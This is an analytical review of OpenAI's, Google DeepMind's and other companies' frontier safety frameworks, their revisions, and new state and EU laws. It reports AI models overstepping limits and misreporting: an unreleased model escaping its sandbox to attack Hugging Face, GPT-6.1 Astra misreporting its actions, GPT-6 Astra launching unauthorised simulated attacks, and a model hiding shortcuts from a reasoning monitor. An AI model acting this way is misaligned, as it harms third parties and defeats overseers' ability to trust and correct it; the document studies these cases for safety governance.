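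Since 2025, OpenAI has instead promised to write a Safeguards Report for a model that crosses a threshold. The report must list the ways the model could cause severe harm, the evidence that each safeguard works, and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Stein-Perlman called this standard "super vague" in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, because anyone would want the risk sufficiently minimized at any level of danger.

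OpenAI also added an exception like the one in Anthropic's 2024 policy. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's exception lacked this last requirement, though it demands little if the other developer has almost no safeguards.

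The 2023 rule on development made even less sense to Stein-Perlman. A company usually adds refusals and monitoring to a model before releasing it, so it is unclear what a rating "with safeguards" means while the model is in training. In OpenAI's example, the company expects a model to become Critical in cybersecurity within six months, so it must stop training until it has safeguards that will keep the model at High. The advisory group consults the relevant teams and the chief executive approves the plan, but OpenAI never describes the safeguards. Removing dangerous material from the training data is the best candidate on OpenAI's list, since the model might then never learn the ability. This would probably be difficult for hacking, which draws on ordinary programming skill.

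Mowshowitz thought OpenAI should not count safeguards at this point unless they worked continuously, because nobody knows whether training a Critical model is itself safe. The 2025 rule is much closer to his view. If a model is Critical in any category, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The rule is clear and strict, but it applies only if someone decides the model is Critical.

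### Internal use and Microsoft

Stein-Perlman found nothing directly about internal deployment in the 2023 framework. A footnote supports him by defining deployment as releasing a technology "for external impact". OpenAI could therefore use a High model throughout the company without the safeguards it would need before release to customers. It did have to protect the model's weights, possibly by limiting which employees had access, and the development rule applied to Critical models whether or not they were released. Neither rule addressed harm that a High model might cause while doing OpenAI's own work.

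In 2025 OpenAI partly closed this gap. A model rated High in cybersecurity now needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. The corresponding entry for a model rated High in AI self-improvement requires only security controls, which is odd because an AI company would use such a model mainly for its own research. In a separate table on abilities it is still studying, OpenAI proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for any High model that can also act alone for long periods.

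The last objection concerned Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner. Stein-Perlman wrote that OpenAI "seems to be legally required" to share its models with Microsoft, which the framework did not bind. If so, Microsoft could release a model that OpenAI had held back as too dangerous. Mowshowitz called this a giant hole and noted that Google DeepMind's framework applied to all of Google. The 2023 text does not mention Microsoft. Its closest provision is "alerting distribution partners", which would warn Microsoft but not stop it. A commenter had pointed out in 2023 that the companies' agreement did not extend to AGI, though a model might become dangerous before it qualified as AGI. The main text of the 2025 version does not address the problem either.

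### GPT-4o and the missing audits

Stein-Perlman's remark that OpenAI had struggled to implement its framework seems to be based mainly on its handling of GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024. OpenAI had promised a public scorecard with a rating for each risk category, both with and without safeguards. At the release, it said only that GPT-4o did not score above Medium in any category. That summer it added a "Risk Scorecard" to the model's web page, but this gave only a single overall rating of Medium. Stein-Perlman objected less to the delay than to OpenAI taking credit for following the framework. He wrote that it would probably have been fine if the company had admitted it was behind schedule and explained its plan.

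The press also reported that OpenAI had rushed the tests and had too little time with the final model. Stein-Perlman did not think this was always serious, since a company can test a slightly earlier version if it leaves enough margin for error. Anthropic's policy included such a margin, but OpenAI's seemed to depend on testing the model it was about to release. He later added that OpenAI's wording was ambiguous and might require tests only when effective compute doubled. The rushed testing was therefore a worse sign at OpenAI than it would have been at Anthropic, but it was not clearly a breach.

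OpenAI also twice misdescribed its rule to the public, saying it would not release a model that crossed the "medium" threshold until it had added safeguards. The framework required this only at the High threshold.

In August 2024 OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card, with test results and a rating for each category. The card left out only a row for unknown dangers, and Stein-Perlman had never thought that row made sense. This is good support for his judgment that OpenAI was "mostly on track now", though OpenAI should have published the information with the model, about three months earlier.

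As far as Stein-Perlman could tell in November, the outside audits still had not happened. In 2023 OpenAI had written that qualified, independent third parties would audit its ratings and safeguards. But it had left the frequency to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership or the board, so eleven months without an audit did not break the promise. Under the weaker 2025 version, OpenAI will work with outside testers only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". Since OpenAI decides when that is, an outsider could hardly ever show that it had broken the promise.

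### Astra and the rule to halt

OpenAI still relied on the framework in May 2026, when its separate document on its legal obligations called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). A dispute soon followed over who was carrying it out. According to Constantin (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains.

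That summer, an unreleased OpenAI model also escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Astra was not involved, but on 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and described its measures as a way to continue development safely.

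Eleven days later, OpenAI reported a wider slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI was now monitoring all of Astra's work with software tools, and estimated that this added about 20% to the computing cost of the work covered. It also acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training and internal use of models with tools, a gap that made Stein-Perlman's worry about internal deployment a practical one.

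These measures were burdensome, but they fell short of the halt that the 2025 version requires for a Critical model. Astra training could continue where it met the new security requirements. OpenAI could answer that it had never determined that Astra was Critical, only that it could not rule this out. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, a model that might have crossed a threshold was treated as if it had. OpenAI's halt rule has no such provision, so the company may have complied with its wording. Its conduct is harder to reconcile with the rule's purpose, which was to stop development until OpenAI had worked out what safeguards a Critical model needed. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but in August 2026 it was still promising to do so.

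### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

By late September OpenAI had released one version of the model, GPT-6 Astra, and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It cancelled that release on 28 September, confirming that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One measured whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately.

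The 2025 framework did not clearly require this decision. Its thresholds are based on a model's capabilities, not on how often it deceives people or exceeds its instructions. Such behaviour matters only when OpenAI judges its safeguards. GPT-6.1 Astra was very probably High in cybersecurity, since OpenAI had already given that rating to an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI therefore needed safeguards that sufficiently minimized the risk, and poor alignment results would have made it harder to argue that the model could be trusted to follow instructions. But the framework also lets OpenAI argue that monitoring would catch a misaligned model, or that restricted permissions would keep it from doing harm. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a leader who dismissed the dangers could have approved the release on those grounds. The framework would therefore have failed the LeCun test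 here, even though OpenAI acted cautiously.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for a "seemingly unilateral" decision but argues that such a decision should not be left to a private company. He notes that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and that OpenAI's competitors might be less careful. He also cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's threshold evidently allowed some of this behaviour, and outsiders cannot tell from the framework how much.

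On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI also proposed a stricter rule for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. OpenAI was working on a framework to codify the practice. If it adopts such a rule, it will have to explain what protects a model during training. Stein-Perlman could not find that explanation in the original framework.

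## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the companies that had only promised a policy

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, days before a summit in Seoul at which sixteen AI companies promised to write such policies. The framework was six pages long, and Stein-Perlman found no plan in it for responding if a model had a dangerous ability. The company has revised it three times since. The current version connects dangers to safeguards, but its exceptions leave most decisions to the company.

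### The framework of May 2024

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) has seven capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. The company set them by identifying how a model could cause severe harm and the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. For example, a model reaches the first autonomy level if it can independently acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. Google DeepMind worried that someone could misuse such a model on a large scale, because a shortage of money or computers would no longer limit them.

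Google DeepMind planned to run "early warning evaluations", which a model should pass some time before it reaches a capability level. It aimed to repeat them after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, which is further training after the main training run. At Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold yearly growth, a sixfold increase would take about six months. A test for the autonomy level therefore has to detect the ability well before it is fully developed, perhaps by checking whether a model can manage single steps such as renting a server. Google DeepMind had a head start because its researchers had already published tests of what they called self-proliferation.

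Once a model passed the tests, the company would write a response plan using two scales of safeguards. The security scale runs from 0, ordinary industry practice, to 4, where people generally cannot access the model's weights even with a colleague's approval. The deployment scale runs from 0, ordinary safety training and filters, to 3, where the company is highly confident that nobody can use the dangerous ability. Google DeepMind called the technical means of reaching level 3 on the deployment scale an open research problem.

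Stein-Perlman's main finding was that the framework did not connect these scales to the capability levels. A reader cannot tell from it whether a model that copies itself needs security level 1 or 4. The shared numbering is misleading, because level 1 on one scale does not correspond to level 1 on another. Google DeepMind listed the missing connection as future work. Stein-Perlman concluded that the framework had no plan for responding to dangerous abilities and didn't "really contain other commitments".

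Stein-Perlman should have mentioned one clause in Google DeepMind's framework that comes closer to a commitment than his review suggests. Under it, the company would pause deployment or development "or implement additional protocols" if a model reached the test thresholds before its safeguards were ready. But a more precise test counted as an additional protocol, so the company could keep training while it tested again. It also promised only "appropriate" safeguards, without defining them. His conclusion is therefore still fair.

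### A reply from Google DeepMind

Stein-Perlman had made this case at greater length in *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* (May 2024). He noted that the framework often uses the word "aim" but never "commit". The testing plans seemed reasonable to him, but he gave the company little credit because it was free to drop them. He thought six of the seven levels described abilities that would be a very big deal even by ordinary standards. He would not call the levels too high, though, because that depends on what a company does when a model reaches them.

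A senior Google DeepMind researcher replied in the comments that "deployment" meant release outside the company unless otherwise stated. The researcher said the safeguards dealt only with misuse because the company expected deliberate misuse to appear before harm from misaligned models. The company preferred to try the framework for a while and fix its problems before committing to it, since the science was young and best practices would change. The researcher added that the company was already running the tests and had published results for Gemini 1.5.

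The argument for waiting looks better now than it did in 2024, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both weakened promises they made early. But the reply gave no date for the trial to end, and outsiders cannot hold a company to an aim. The prediction about misuse was roughly right. In August 2025 Google DeepMind reported that a model might have dangerous knowledge of weapons, about a year before an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox. That left little time to prepare for the risk that worried Stein-Perlman more, which was that an AI system would scheme and escape while its developer was using it internally.

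### Three revisions

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, published on 4 February 2025, added the missing link between misuse thresholds and security by recommending a security level for each threshold. The levels come from a five-step scale by the research organisation RAND, on which level 5 is meant to stop even the most capable states. Models that cross the weapons or cyberattack thresholds get level 2, and a model that can fully automate AI research gets level 4. For deployment, the company replaced its scale with a procedure in which it develops safeguards, writes a safety case, and makes the model generally available only after an internal body finds the case adequate.

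The security recommendation probably required little new work. In 2024 Google DeepMind had described the first step above its existing security as roughly RAND level 3, so level 2 did not go beyond what it already planned. The company also recommended the levels to the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether other companies adopted them too. The clause on pausing became weaker, since a response plan now "may involve" pausing development.

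This version dropped the autonomy level and replaced the sixfold and three-month intervals with an intention to test "regularly". It also added two levels for deceptive alignment, the company's term for AI systems that purposefully undermine human control. At the lower level, an automated monitor would read the model's written reasoning in high-stakes uses. At the higher level, where such monitoring no longer works, the company had only research under way.

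Version 3.0 followed on 22 September 2025. It added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework. Google DeepMind (2025) also described its risk assessments in more detail, including explicit decisions on whether a risk is acceptable.

Google DeepMind published *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, the latest version it lists, on 17 April 2026. It adds Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. It also raises the recommended security for weapons and cyberattacks to "2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or private groups. The rules for AI research and misalignment now cover "high-risk" internal deployment. The misuse rules on deployment still apply only to outside release, because the company considers background checks and access restrictions enough to address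 misuse by its own staff.

The first threshold for AI research shows how the safeguards became more definite while the threshold became less so:

| Version | What a model must do | Safeguards attached |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Be able to speed up AI research significantly, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress | None specified |
| February 2025 | Be able to speed up AI progress substantially, or have done so, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Security level 3; safety case before general release |
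| April 2026 | Have already sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | Security level 3; safety case before outside release or high-risk internal use |

Under the 2026 wording, a model reaches the threshold only after the acceleration has happened. The company's alert thresholds are supposed to give earlier warning, but without a figure, nobody outside the company can tell how much earlier.

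Google DeepMind may also use weaker security than recommended if it matches the protection of other models with similar abilities. If every company protects its models badly, each can cite the others to justify it. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new levels and the higher security standard but found that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability. It called the new governance section thin. The section is one paragraph long and names no responsible body, whereas the February 2025 version named three councils.

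### Late safety reports

Google DeepMind had aimed to implement the original framework by early 2025. Outsiders can confirm that the testing took place. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that one of the company's models crossed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, though not the critical level. Outsiders can less easily tell whether the rest of the framework was in place on time, because the 2024 version included no promise to publish results or to announce that a model had passed a test.

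The main dispute concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in late March 2025 without a safety report. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) contrasted this with Google's 2023 promise at the White House to publish a report, including tests for dangerous abilities, for every major public release more powerful than existing models. Google told them on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that more documentation was "forthcoming", but a week later it had published none. It also did not answer when they asked whether British or American government testers had examined the model.

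By 9 May Google had published a model card, a short summary of a model's properties and tests. Google wrote in the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating its safety commitments, as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. The activist group PauseAI organised the letter.

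Google acted against the purpose of the White House promise, because the public was already using the model and Google's practice would let it delay a detailed report for as long as it called a model a preview. This did not breach Google's framework, which did not require publication.

Google's reporting has improved since then. It published a separate *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* on how it applied the framework to that model, which came out in November 2025. In the model card for the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google disclosed that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to an excerpt published by ConductAtlas.

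Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and gave it first to a select group of cyber defenders (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). The safety report came in October. The framework allows this kind of gap because the company may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is much broader than anything the company published about Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring. It covers both critical and tracked levels, and includes tests by outsiders and checks for whether the model recognised tests and deliberately did badly on them. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI was automating some parts of the work. If that is right, the company has not reached its first AI research threshold.

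*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a blog post on the same model, includes evidence about the monitoring the framework relies on. It describes a training run that accidentally penalised a model for the shortcuts it mentioned in its written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that reads the reasoning would have shown an improvement. Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, but the framework's thresholds and safeguards include no such rule.

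### The promises made in Seoul

When Stein-Perlman wrote his review, several other companies had promised to publish policies by February 2025 under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty signatories still had none ten months after the deadline. The twelve were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

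METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve policies, the exceptions being Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's. Without thresholds, a policy cannot link a test result to a particular response. Cohere's policy is mainly about harms such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. Only eight of the twelve policies set conditions for halting a model's development.

In May 2024 Stein-Perlman wrote that Meta had "nothing like an RSP". Meta had begun testing its Llama 3 models for weapons knowledge and some hacking skills, but had not promised to act on the results. It has since published a framework covering cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, in which it promises to stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk. This commitment is firmer than Google DeepMind's clause on pausing, but the threshold depends on whether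 the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta could argue that its model was below the threshold if a competitor's model could give an attacker the same help.

Stein-Perlman was harsher about xAI. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), he called its plan for misaligned models "deeply confused". The company would measure how often a model lies or flatters in certain situations and, if necessary, train or prompt it to be more honest. A model that schemes subtly could score well on these tests, so the plan would miss the most dangerous case. xAI also claimed that it could stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its models. He found this very implausible, because even Google did not claim as much.

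He added that companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were doing "basically nothing on safety". Meta had already published its framework by then, so he evidently did not think doing so had changed much. The remark is too brief to count as a review of Meta's policy.

### From weak models to strong safeguards

Stein-Perlman (2025) turned from the companies' promises to their evidence that their models were safe. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, published on 9 June, he argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually did not explain why their test results showed that a model was safe. The models often looked capable in the tests, especially in biology and hacking. A company might report that its model did well on a set of biology questions and then conclude that the model could not help a novice much, without stating what score would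 have led to a different conclusion. He also thought the companies were getting weaker performance from their models than a determined user could, and publishing too little for outsiders to judge the difference.

This objection is serious for policies that depend so heavily on tests, though it does not show that the models were dangerous. Other researchers have tried to improve the reports. McCaslin and colleagues drew up STREAM, a checklist of what a company should disclose about its chemical and biological tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from that spring with the checklist.

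By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, enough to help extremists but not states. The companies could no longer argue that the models were too weak to do harm, and had to show that their safeguards against misuse and theft worked.

On misuse, Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published reasonable plans and decent evidence, though not a complete safety case. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards, not even whether it used its filters to block dangerous answers. xAI reported filters without explaining them, and its model still answered direct questions about making the nerve agent sarin. He allowed that xAI might have intended this, if the filters were narrow but effective.

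He was more critical of Google DeepMind's security. The company had applied RAND security level 2, as its framework recommended, and he found this entirely credible. But he thought current models needed level 3, because criminals might steal the weights and publish them. That standard is debatable, since he accepted that theft of 2025's models would increase biological risk only somewhat. He was mainly worried about later models that speed up AI research, for which he wanted level 5, while Google DeepMind's plans went only as far as level 4.

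### Laws on published frameworks

Several governments have since turned parts of these voluntary policies into obligations. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish, "implement" and "comply with" a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law also requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days and protects whistleblowers. A company that ignored its own policy used to risk only criticism, but now it breaks the law. Companies still choose their own thresholds, however, so the law gives them a reason to prefer wording like Google DeepMind's "aim" to a firm promise.

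The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, has stricter content requirements than the Californian law. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Requiring a tier beyond the model's current level is a weaker form of Anthropic's abandoned promise to define each safety level before it was needed. Requiring measurable tiers addresses Stein-Perlman's complaint about imprecise thresholds more directly than the Californian law does. Google DeepMind's current cyber threshold, help sufficient for "additional expected harm at severe scale", would be hard to measure without further detail.

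New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), they must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California requires. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, so the fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a major release.

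Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily promised outside reviews, but from 2028 the law will set at least the timing.
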